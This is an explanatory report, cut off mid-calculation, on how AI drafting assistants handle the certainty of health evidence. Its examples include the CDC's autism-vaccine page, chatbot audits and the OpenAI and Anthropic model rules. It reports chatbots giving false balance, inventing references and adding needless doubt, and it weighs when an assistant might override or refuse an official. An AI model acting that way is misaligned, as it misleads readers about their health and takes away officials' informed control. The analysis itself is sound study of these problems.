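A drafting assistant should keep every claim as certain as the source states it, and state who was studied and how many studies there were. It should not add advice, limitations or doubts that the source does not contain. If it cuts a qualification to save space, it should list that qualification below the draft.

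Nobody has tested this exact wording, and results with similar prompts suggest it would miss many cases. The list of cuts would at least let the official restore something important.

Asking the model to compare its draft with the source in a separate request may catch more changes in certainty. When Du and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on short extracts, it classified their certainty correctly 78% of the time but kept the original level in fewer than half of its basic rewrites. It could often recognise a hedge that it would have dropped while writing. The second request should ask for a list of differences rather than another rewrite, because a model asked to correct the draft may introduce new distortions.

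## Doubt and certainty that the evidence does not support

Changing a hedge is a mistake only when the new wording fits the evidence worse than the old. Officials can make this mistake as easily as language models can. Within two months in 2025, American officials cast doubt on a well-supported conclusion about autism and presented a doubtful one as nearly settled.

False doubt is wording that presents a well-supported conclusion as open. False balance sets a well-supported claim beside a poorly supported one as though the evidence favoured them about equally. An honest hedge states a doubt that the evidence really leaves. Here are invented examples from a notice about contaminated water:

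| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest hedge | "Boiling kills the germs in your water, but it does not remove lead." |
| False doubt | "Studies have not ruled out that boiled water can still give you cholera." |
| False balance | "Health officials recommend boiling water, while others prefer to purify it with crystals." |

All three sentences are literally true. Nobody has tested every pot of boiled water, and some people do trust crystals. Checking each sentence for truth will not catch the problem, so a reviewer has to ask whether the level of doubt in the draft matches the evidence.

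A quick way to check a statement of doubt is to replace the suspected cause with an absurd one. If the statement is still true, it gives readers no information about the original cause. A critic quoted in Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) did this with the CDC's new text on vaccines, remarking that the agency might as well say chicken nuggets might cause autism.

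### The CDC's page on autism and vaccines

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC told parents on its website that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. In the new version of the page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have "not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It adds that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

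HHS, the CDC's parent department, defended the change through its spokesman Andrew Nixon, who said the department was updating the site to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science", according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*. On the page, the CDC cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. It argues that the old statement broke this law because no study supports the claim that the vaccines given in the first year of life do not cause autism.

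Part of this defence is accurate. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A federal review in 2021 found no new studies on that question. The evidence against a link is much stronger for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and the CDC could have said that a flat statement about all vaccines covers claims with different amounts of direct support.

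But there can be evidence about a vaccine even if no one has studied it by itself. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* explains that researchers have studied most infant vaccines in some way, usually by testing a specific idea about how they might cause autism. They have looked at a mercury-based preservative, aluminium (which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response) and the total number of proteins and sugars in the vaccines a child receives. These studies found no link either.

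The CDC also holds the two sides to different standards. It discounts the MMR studies because they are observational, although it would be unethical to withhold the vaccine from children at random to test whether it causes autism. Yet it cites a 2014 study that compared trends in autism with trends in the aluminium content of the vaccine schedule. That is a weaker kind of observational study because it doesn't link each child's vaccinations to that child's diagnosis.

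A stronger study of aluminium followed more than 1.2 million Danish children and found no association with autism. From its supplementary tables, the CDC picked out a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The editor of the journal that published the study pointed out that its secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect at all and every comparison used the usual 5% threshold for significance, chance alone would be expected to produce about

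540 × 0.05 = 27

significant results, and roughly half of them would point towards harm. Quoting one of these without mentioning the other comparisons creates doubt that the study as a whole does not support.

Scientists and doctors rejected the new page almost at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited more than 40 high-quality studies that had found no link among over 5.6 million people in seven countries. Anders Hviid, a Danish epidemiologist who worked on several of the main studies, told FactCheck.org that the page was "a reversal of the burden of proof".

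Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, told CIDRAP News that the agency's scientists were not involved in the change. If so, people who had not assessed the evidence wrote the text, as with the British dossier on Iraq, but this time the rewrite added doubt.

The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk. At first, it explained in a footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had helped Robert F. Kennedy Jr. become health secretary. The clear implication was that the agency did not believe its own heading.

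Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the CDC replaced the footnote in July 2026 and changed nothing else. The asterisk now leads to the statement that "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism". Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, said it is false that scientists don't know what causes autism, because they know a great deal about its causes, which are mainly genetic. Even if the footnote were true, it would be a poor reason to doubt the heading, since researchers can rule out a sizeable effect of one exposure without knowing what causes a condition.

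The text was still on the CDC's website in early September 2026, as was a citation of a hepatitis B study that its publisher had retracted in May for "fundamental methodological flaws". NOTUS had reported the citation in July, in *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence that vaccines cause autism.

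This is a problem for a drafting assistant that searches official websites. If a county health department asked it to summarise the CDC's page, the assistant could do so faithfully, with every hedge intact, and still convey doubt that the evidence does not support. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare the draft with the scientific reviews behind the page.

### How large an effect could remain

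A large study can show that any effect must be small, but no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. A useful draft therefore gives the largest effect that is still consistent with the evidence.

Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, about 95% of whom had the MMR vaccine. Doctors diagnosed autism in 6,517 of the children, 5,992 of them vaccinated and 525 unvaccinated. The researchers compared how quickly new diagnoses appeared in each group, taking account of age, sex, birth year, other vaccines, autistic siblings and other risk factors. They expressed the result as a hazard ratio:

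hazard ratio = rate of diagnosis among vaccinated children / rate among unvaccinated children

The result was a ratio of 0.93, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. The vaccinated children had a slightly lower rate of diagnosis, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one.

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of cases. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of cases in the two groups, the limits are roughly

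hazard ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)).

Entering 0.93, 5,992 and 525 gives 0.85 and 1.02, which match the published limits. More cases make the square root smaller, but it never reaches zero, so the interval always has some width. If a vaccine has no effect, the estimate will settle near 1 and the interval will almost always extend a little above it, so "Studies have not ruled out a link" would remain true however many children the researchers follow.

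An earlier Danish study of 537,303 other children included only 738 cases of autism. For autistic disorder, one of the diagnoses on the autism spectrum, the upper limit of its confidence interval was 1.24, which is consistent with an increase of up to 24%. In the 2019 study, the upper limit was 1.13 for the same diagnosis and 1.02 for all autism diagnoses together. The CDC's sentence would have been equally true after either study, so readers can't learn from it what the second study added.

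A percentage increase also means little without the starting risk. About 1% of the children in the 2019 study had an autism diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

extra cases in every 10,000 children. In a country where doctors diagnose 3% of children, the same ratio would allow about 6. Parents who read that a link has "not been ruled out" have no way of knowing that the numbers are this small. MedShadow, a health website, suggests that anxious parents will hear the CDC's sentence as a hint that vaccines may really cause autism.

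The bound accounts for chance but not for bias. Hviid and colleagues acknowledge this by adding "assuming unbiased results" to their conclusion that even minute increases in risk are unlikely. They didn't check individual medical charts, and a diagnosis can come well after the first symptoms. If symptoms led some parents to avoid the vaccine, or led others to see a doctor who then gave it, the comparison could understate or overstate the risk.

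The study is also much less informative about some groups of children than others. Among children who had an autistic sibling when they entered the study, the hazard ratio was 2.69, but the interval ran from 0.58 to 12.43 because only 37 of these children had a diagnosis, including 5 who were unvaccinated. When the researchers also counted siblings diagnosed later, the ratio fell to 1.15 (0.71 to 1.87). Writing "MMR may nearly triple the risk of autism in some families" would create false doubt, because it gives the most alarming estimate without mentioning how little data that estimate is based on. Claiming that the vaccine protects girls from autism would be just as misleading, even though their hazard ratio was 0.79 (0.64 to 0.97).

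An assistant could hedge honestly by saying that this study included too few children with autistic siblings to rule out a moderate increase for them. It should also mention that an American study, cited by Hviid and colleagues, looked specifically at such children and found no link.

Here is a fair report of the main result:

> A study of about 657,000 Danish children found no sign that the MMR vaccine raises the risk of autism. If there is any increase, it is probably no more than about 2 extra cases in every 10,000 children. Other large studies have also found no link.

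"The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" is reasonable wording for a heading or a short leaflet. Under GRADE's scheme, writers state high-certainty findings with a plain verb and no "may" or "probably". The CDC acknowledges, even on its revised page, that expert reviews found no association between MMR and autism "with a high strength of evidence". An agency that added "but no study can rule out every possible effect" would have to add it to every other safety statement it publishes.

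The Danish bound covers only MMR, and the CDC's sentence is about infant vaccines. Hviid and colleagues did report that children with no early vaccinations had slightly *more* autism diagnoses (hazard ratio 1.17, 0.98 to 1.38). That comparison did not account for other differences between families, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no support to the idea that infant vaccines are harmful. A fair draft about those vaccines could read:

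> Researchers have tested ingredients that people suspected, including aluminium, and the total amount of vaccine proteins and sugars that children receive, and found no link with autism. They have not tested every infant vaccine separately for a link.

This version keeps the true part of the CDC's argument, which is the lack of separate tests, and gives readers the evidence they need to judge how much that lack matters.

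### Acetaminophen in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025, President Trump expressed more certainty than the evidence supported when he said at the White House that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol, sold as Tylenol) during pregnancy "can be associated with a very increased risk of autism". He urged pregnant women to "fight like hell" not to take it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, was much more cautious in writing. It said the same day that it was starting to change acetaminophen's label to reflect evidence that use in pregnancy *may* be associated with a higher risk of autism and ADHD. In a letter to doctors, it said that many studies had described an association, but that "a causal relationship has not been established" and some studies had contrary results. It asked doctors to consider minimising use for routine low fevers, while noting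 that the drug was the safest over-the-counter option for pain and fever in pregnancy.

Trump kept a hedge, "can be associated", but he added a claim about the size of the effect, "very increased", and made a far firmer recommendation than the FDA gave doctors.

The studies do not support a large effect. Officials relied partly on a 2025 review by Prada and colleagues, which covered 46 studies of autism, ADHD and other developmental conditions. Of these, 27 reported a positive association with acetaminophen use in pregnancy. The reviewers recommended cautious, limited use rather than complete avoidance. The main difficulty is that the fever, infection or painful condition for which a woman takes the drug might itself affect the child, as might genes that the mother and child share. In a simple comparison, any such effects would appear to come from the drug.

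Ahlqvist and colleagues studied nearly 2.5 million Swedish children and reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that the hazard ratio for autism after any use of acetaminophen in pregnancy was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08). They then compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not another, which removes much of the influence of shared genes and family circumstances. The ratio fell to 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

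That is good evidence against a large effect, though it isn't conclusive. Only about 7.5% of the mothers had a record of taking acetaminophen, far fewer than in most other studies, so the researchers probably counted many users as non-users. Such errors tend to hide a real difference. Nobody has ruled out a small effect of acetaminophen or a tiny effect of MMR, but that doesn't justify telling people that either danger is real.

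An agency may still give precautionary advice on weak evidence, but GRADE's exceptions depend on having little to regret if the advice turns out to be wrong. A pregnant woman who avoids acetaminophen may leave a high fever untreated, which carries its own risks, or take a less safe painkiller. A draft that matched the evidence might say:

> Some studies have found slightly more autism among children whose mothers took acetaminophen in pregnancy. The largest study comparing siblings did not, and nobody has shown that the drug causes autism. Don't leave a high fever untreated. If you need acetaminophen, take the lowest dose that works, for as short a time as possible, and talk to your doctor if you need it often.

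An assistant drafting from this announcement would have had two official accounts that differed sharply in certainty. It should have used the letter's claim about the evidence and told the official that the accounts conflicted. If the official still asks for the stronger version, what the assistant should do depends on whose judgement an official draft should express.

### False balance in chatbot answers

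Language models can produce false balance even without a misleading official source. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026.

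BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the raters paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, but it does not say how many answers had this fault. For example, Particle.news' *Audit Finds Health Chatbots Frequently Mislead on Medical Advice*, an automated news summary, reports that when asked for treatments better than chemotherapy, the chatbots often gave a brief warning and then listed herbal medicine, acupuncture and special diets.

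Even if the warning in such an answer is entirely accurate, the list creates false balance by presenting unproven treatments as options that a patient might reasonably weigh against chemotherapy. Tiller and colleagues found that the chatbots' answers were generally confident and had few caveats, so false balance does not require much hedging. Changing how much a model hedges would therefore not fix the problem.

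Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. This suggests that an official who asks a drafting assistant for "alternatives" or "both sides" is more likely to get false balance than one who asks what the evidence supports. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, perhaps because there is plenty of good information on these subjects.

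One figure from the audit is probably wrong. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, which would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined. Yet in the same press release, it also says that answer quality did not differ significantly between chatbots. The 29 is more likely to be Grok's total of somewhat and highly problematic answers.

The 50% figure is also a poor guide to everyday use. The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have made problems look more common than they are. The models they tested are now nearly two years old, and developers have replaced them several times.

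Newer tests give mixed results, but they do not measure false balance. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8, 4 each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18% and 50% of its references on questions about rosacea, a skin condition. Neither subject attracts the organised misinformation that surrounds vaccines, so a model could do well on both and still give a debunked claim equal space.

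Current models may be less likely to repeat a debunked claim but more likely to add needless doubt to a sound one. GPT-6 Astra added such doubt when Liao and colleagues asked it to revise scientific papers. In public guidance, a drafting assistant should give each position space in proportion to its evidence. If it has to mention a debunked claim because many readers have heard it, it should say in the same sentence that the evidence is against the claim.

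## Whose judgement an official draft should express

An official who has read the evidence may still want a notice to sound more certain, or less certain, than the evidence justifies. The drafting assistant then has to follow the official, follow the evidence, or find a way to do both. The choice is easier if the assistant distinguishes between three things that are all called confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

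In an invented example, the maker of a throat spray says it protects care home staff from flu. Two small trials found fewer infections among people who used it, and a health agency's assessors graded the evidence as low certainty. The agency recommends the spray anyway because it is cheap and easy to use. The agency's press office wants the notice to read "The spray prevents flu." A language model whose training data about the spray came mostly from enthusiastic news stories might give an 85% chance that it works.

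| Kind of confidence | What determines it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The certainty the evidence warrants | The studies, as competent assessors judge them | Low: the spray "may prevent" flu |
| The confidence the agency has decided to state | Officials | High: the spray "prevents" flu |
| The model's own confidence | Its training and any documents it has retrieved | 85% |

Here the model and the press office roughly agree, so checking the draft against the model's opinion would miss problems that checking it against the assessors' grade would find. The assessors can be mistaken too, but they have written down their reasons, so other people can dispute them. An assistant should therefore compare the draft with the evidence assessment whenever it has one, and treat its own estimate only as a reason to look again.

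The agency can recommend the spray as firmly as it likes, but its approval doesn't make the claim "The spray prevents flu" any truer. The dispute about deference is mostly about claims like this.

### The argument for deferring to the agency

1. Officials answer to ministers, legislators, courts and voters for what they publish. A language model answers to nobody.
2. The agency may hold unpublished data, such as outbreak reports or a manufacturer's files.
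3. A model's training data stops at some date, so the model may be out of date.
4. The assistant should therefore state whatever confidence the agency has chosen, without comment.

The first three points are true often enough to matter. They support giving the official the last word, but not doing so "without comment".

Officials can answer only for decisions they know they have made. If a press officer types "make this punchier" and the assistant changes "may prevent" to "prevents", nobody has decided to overstate the evidence. If the assistant points out the change, the officer can decide whether to keep it and can defend that decision. An assistant that defers to the user also may not be deferring to the agency, because a press officer, an assessor and a director may all disagree. The CDC's own scientists, for example, had no part in rewriting its page on autism, according to its former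 chief medical officer.

Agencies often learn things before anyone else, but readers can't inspect unpublished data. The Surgisphere affair showed how badly things can go when people act on data that no outsider has seen. The notice can say in one clause that the data are unpublished, so that readers know what the claim is based on: "Early results, which we have not yet published, suggest that the spray works."

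The worry about outdated models is the strongest of the three, and a strong reason not to let a model overrule an official based only on its training data. A model whose training ended in March 2020 would have changed the April advice on masks back to the old version. But the worry doesn't apply to comparing a draft with an assessment that the agency finished last week.

### The argument against silent deference

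1. Readers take a health notice as a report of the evidence.
2. If the notice states more or less certainty than the evidence warrants, readers will form a false belief.
3. An assistant that writes such a notice and keeps quiet helps to deceive them.

The first premise holds for claims but not for bare instructions such as "Boil your water." Schneider and colleagues' experiments support it, because people treated a figure with no quality label much like one labelled as high quality. Some adults probably discount official claims because they know governments try to persuade them, but they can't tell which sentences to discount, and a reader who discounts all of them will also ignore good advice.

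The second premise needs a limit, because small changes, such as a switch of tense, will mislead almost nobody. If an assistant flagged every such change, officials would soon learn to ignore its notes, so it should flag only changes that could alter what a reader believes or does.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a draft goes to an official before it goes to the public. If the assistant tells the official about the mismatch in a note, it has deceived nobody. But the public never sees the note, and if the official publishes the sentence unchanged, readers end up with the same false belief, in words the assistant wrote. A note therefore resolves the complaint about silence, but not the harder question of how misleading and how harmful a sentence has to be before the assistant should refuse to write it.

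### Four policies

| Policy | What the official receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write as told | "The spray prevents flu." | The official may never learn of the mismatch |
| Write and flag | The same sentence, with a note that the assessors graded the evidence as low certainty | An official who wants to mislead people can ignore the note |
| Decline that sentence only | The rest of the notice, a marked gap and an accurate alternative | The assistant may be wrong, and the delay could matter in an emergency |
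| Substitute the model's view | "The spray very probably prevents flu", with no note | The official may publish a claim that nobody at the agency chose |

Substitution isn't the same as accuracy. In this example it replaces one overstatement with another.

A rough calculation shows when a note is worth having. Suppose the model and the official disagree about a sentence, exactly one of them is right, and *p* is the chance that it is the model. Writing as told leaves an error with probability *p*, and substituting leaves one with probability 1 − *p*. If the assistant flags the sentence instead, the official reconsiders. Let *h* be the chance that the official accepts a correct note and *w* the chance that the official accepts a mistaken one. The chance of an error is then

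*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*w*.

In an invented example, officials accept 70% of the model's correct notes and 10% of its mistaken ones. If the model is right in 30% of disagreements, writing as told leaves an error in 30% of them, substituting the model's judgement leaves one in 70%, and flagging the disagreement leaves one in 16%. At these acceptance rates, flagging leaves fewer errors than writing as told when the model is right in more than 12.5% of disagreements, and fewer than substituting when it is right in less than 75%.

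It is better to use a reliable model to raise *h* than to overrule the official. The assistant could, for example, quote the relevant line of the assessment in the note. Language models are improving quickly, and on some subjects *p* may already be above 75%, where accuracy alone would favour overruling. But an overruled official would sign a claim without knowing that it differed from the one requested, which defeats the purpose of having an accountable person. And if many agencies use the same model, one mistake could appear in all their notices at once.

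The formula also shows that flagging fails when the official knows the sentence is misleading and doesn't care, because *h* and *w* are then both zero and the chance of an error goes back to *p*. Declining to write the sentence helps only a little more, because the official can type four words without help. For the same reason, a refusal inconveniences an honest official whom the assistant has misjudged only slightly.

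A sensible default is for the assistant to write what the official asks for and flag any concerns in a note. It should decline to write a sentence only when the official has seen the note, offers no further evidence and still wants a claim that would mislead readers about their health. The assistant can include its own estimate in the note, but should never add it to the draft without telling the official.

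### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI companies have already made some of these choices. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the most authority to OpenAI's own fixed rules, then to instructions from the developer (here, whoever built the drafting tool), and then to those from the user (the official).

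By default, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties by stating something false or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The readers of a health notice are third parties, so leaving out a caveat can break this rule. Only an explicit instruction can override it. On a plain reading, "Make this shorter" does not permit a model to drop an important caveat, but "Delete the sentence about weak evidence" probably does.

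OpenAI adds that a model should comply with developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", though using its output to mislead others may break the company's usage policies. The model may "politely push back", but it should respect the user's final decision and must not become a whistleblower. This is close to writing and flagging, except that OpenAI permits the objection rather than requiring it.

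OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change matters for drafting because an official who writes "now that the evidence is conclusive" may be giving the model such a premise.

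Anthropic's rules for its general-access Claude models leave more to the model's judgement. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to hold calibrated views even when these are "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Taken alone, that seems to allow Claude to replace the agency's view with its own.

However, the honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, which Claude makes in its own voice, and not to performative ones, such as a persuasive essay that a user has asked for. A notice in an agency's name is closer to the essay. So Claude must be calibrated in what it tells the official about the evidence, while the rules on harm govern the notice itself. Under those rules, Claude should consider how likely, severe, reversible and widespread the harm would be, and whether the people affected had agreed to the risk.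 Scale and consent both count against a misleading health notice, since it may reach millions of people who had not agreed to the risk.

Askell and colleagues also say that Claude must not silently substitute something else for what was asked. It may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it is declining. They list unexplained watered-down answers and unnecessary caveats as faults.

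The two companies would therefore treat most drafting requests alike. They seem to differ when an official knowingly and explicitly asks for a misleading sentence. OpenAI's 2025 rules lean towards having the assistant object and then write it, while Anthropic's leave more room to refuse. Anthropic's approach looks better for public health, because the people the sentence would mislead are not in the conversation and can't object. But an official can't be sure beforehand which sentences Claude will refuse to write, and Askell and colleagues concede that relying on judgement makes Claude less predictable.

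Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and the model Assist used in October 2025 predates the constitution's January 2026 text.

### Five requests

Suppose the official drafting the notice about the throat spray writes, "We have hospital data that aren't out yet. Change 'may prevent' to 'prevents'." The assistant can't verify this. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message, and choosing the response that would be best for all of them. Most officials who mention unpublished data probably have some, and a few will have read too much into it. The assistant could write:

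> Early hospital data, which we have not yet published, suggest that the spray prevents flu in care home staff.

The assistant should also ask whether the assessors have seen the data. If the official says the notice can't mention the data, the assistant can reasonably write "prevents" and keep its note, because the official has vouched for the claim. It should be less willing to do this if the claim could lead people to give up something that works, such as the flu vaccine.

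A request to cut the caveat for length is usually legitimate, and the assistant should look for a shorter way to express the same certainty before it gives up on the caveat. This version keeps the "may" and, at 103 characters, fits in one text message:

> Work in a care home? Get the free throat spray from your pharmacist. It may help stop you catching flu.

The size of the trials then goes in the list of cuts below the draft.

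Now suppose the official wants to cut the same caveat because "people won't bother if we sound unsure". The assistant should judge this request, like the one about length, by what readers would believe after the cut. If it judged requests by their stated reasons, officials would just learn to cite length. The cut is acceptable, whatever the motive, if the notice still says "may help" or gives an instruction without making a claim. It is not acceptable if the notice then says "prevents flu", because staff may think they are protected and skip the vaccine.

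The assistant can still help the official to persuade people. "Use the spray before every shift" is as firm as any instruction can be, and "It is free and takes five seconds" is a good reason to follow it, as the shortage was for not buying masks in early 2020. If the official has seen the grade and insists on "prevents", the assistant should hand over the rest with a note:

> [I have left out "The spray prevents flu" because the evidence assessment does not support it. The rest of the notice is complete.]

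The official may instead ask the assistant to add doubt, for example "Some experts question whether the spray is safe." This request deserves as much scrutiny as a request for certainty, but it may not get it. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than of instructions to be more conservative. That makes sense for their example of swearing, but in a health notice, added doubt can look conservative and still mislead people. The assistant should ask which experts question the spray's safety and what evidence they have. If the assessment records a safety concern, it should state that concern specifically. If nobody can name a concern, it should decline to write the sentence, just as it would decline to write "prevents flu".

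Finally, the official may contradict what the model learned in training. Say the official writes that children under five can now use the spray, while the model's training data put the minimum age at 12. The assistant should first search for current guidance. If it finds the new age limit, it can write the sentence without a note. If it finds nothing, it should write the sentence and ask for a source. It should ask before writing only if a mistake would be dangerous, for example if the dose were ten times higher than any it could find. OpenAI gives models similar advice for messages that may contain a slip, such as a missing "not".

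### What governments require

Official rules hold people responsible for the text. The CDC says "a person should be accountable for the final product" and advises agencies to disclose the use of generative AI in public-facing work. Its principle that outputs should "note limits and uncertainties" gives an assistant good reason to flag a missing caveat, but it doesn't settle what should happen when the accountable person wants the uncertainty left out.

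Two executive orders that President Trump signed in 2025 also support stating uncertainty. "Restoring Gold Standard Science", from May, lists nine features of sound federal science, including that it is "communicative of error and uncertainty". The White House science office sent agencies guidance on each feature in June. "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", from July, requires the language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write that order's principles into their contracts.

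Both orders offer weaker protection than they seem to. The July order sets conditions for the models that agencies buy, but an official can still ask such a model for a one-sided text. The head of each agency chooses the senior appointee who enforces the May order, so the order is unlikely to restrain a head who wants a misleading text. Officials can also use a duty to express uncertainty to justify false doubt. HHS invoked "gold standard" science when it defended the CDC's page on autism.

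In Britain, the Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to deceive or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or others. Guidance on propriety requires government communication to be objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical. The word "knowingly" makes it more useful for a drafting assistant to flag uncertainty, because an official who has read a note about the evidence can no longer claim not to have known.

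Government Communications suggests that users of Assist ask it to critique its own output. An official could ask it which claims in a draft go beyond the source. But the people most likely to overstate something by accident won't think to ask, so this won't help them.

### America.gov

A government can also try to settle whose judgement counts by restricting a tool to official sources. The White House did this with America.gov, a chatbot launched on 29 September 2026. It answers the public directly, so no official reviews a draft first. Joe Gebbia, who led the work, said its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

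Restricting a chatbot to official sources keeps out websites that sell miracle cures and makes its answers easy to trace. But it also means the chatbot repeats the confidence agencies have chosen to state, whether or not the evidence warrants it. The chatbot can then pass on false doubt by summarizing a source accurately, as it would with the CDC's autism page. A better model would garble fewer pages, but it couldn't correct an error in its only permitted sources.

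For the CBS News article *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and epidemiologist, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Gounder notes that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On the day the chatbot launched, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". But patients can't get a second opinion on the agencies' advice from a chatbot that answers only from those agencies.

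When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, it may have repeated an error from the page it cites, or it may have misread a sound page. Checking the cited page can show which happened. If the page contains the same mistake, the agency has to correct the page, and changing the model won't help.

Official sources don't always agree with the officials in charge. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot at first contradicted some of the president's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered, although it continued to contradict him on other subjects. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) found that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals.

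People who got a refusal couldn't tell whether the sources didn't cover the subject or somebody had blocked it. A health department could create the same problem by telling its assistant to avoid a controversial vaccine. If an agency restricts its tool this way, the tool should at least tell users that the restriction exists.

A better arrangement is to give the drafting assistant the scientific reviews as well as the agency's own pages, and have it report any conflict between them to the official. If the conflict remains, the notice can attribute the claim, as in "The state health department advises", and link to the reviews. Attribution shows readers whose judgement they are getting, but it doesn't make a misleading claim acceptable.

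## Training a model to state confidence accurately

An assistant given a clear evidence assessment can still write a draft that sounds more or less certain than the assessment. Belem and colleagues found that prompts only partly fix this. Developers can also train the model, but first they have to decide what its stated confidence should match.

### Three training targets

In the throat spray example, the assessed certainty is low, and the model gives an 85% chance that the spray works. Three training targets would lead to three different sentences.

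| Target | What stated confidence should match | Sentence about the spray |
|---|---|---|
| Factual calibration | How often claims like this prove true | "There is a 50% chance that the spray prevents flu", if half of such claims prove true |
| Source fidelity | The certainty in the evidence assessment | "The spray may prevent flu" |
| Faithful calibration | The model's internal confidence | "The spray very probably prevents flu" |

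A model's internal confidence is how consistently it gives the same answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it in the usual way, by sampling several responses and measuring how much they agree. A model that repeats a popular myth every time has an internal confidence of 100%, so if it were faithfully calibrated, it would state the myth without hedging.

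Current models are not very good at matching their wording to their internal confidence either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence.

When an assistant drafts guidance from supplied evidence, source fidelity matters most, because reviewers will check the draft against the agency's assessment. Meeting the other two targets doesn't guarantee that the draft will match. A model with excellent factual calibration might change "low certainty" to "70% likely". That could be a good forecast, but it would replace the agency's assessment with the model's own. Factual calibration is more useful in the assistant's notes to the official, especially when nobody has supplied an assessment.

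Most published training methods aim at factual or faithful calibration. Their scoring rules are still useful for source fidelity, and so are their failures.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort a model's claims into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

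calibration error = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 50 claims at 90% confidence, of which 35 (70%) are true, and 50 claims at 60% confidence, of which 30 (60%) are true. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The Brier score works claim by claim. It is the average of (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If 60% of a class of claims are true, the expected scores for stating 90% and 60% are

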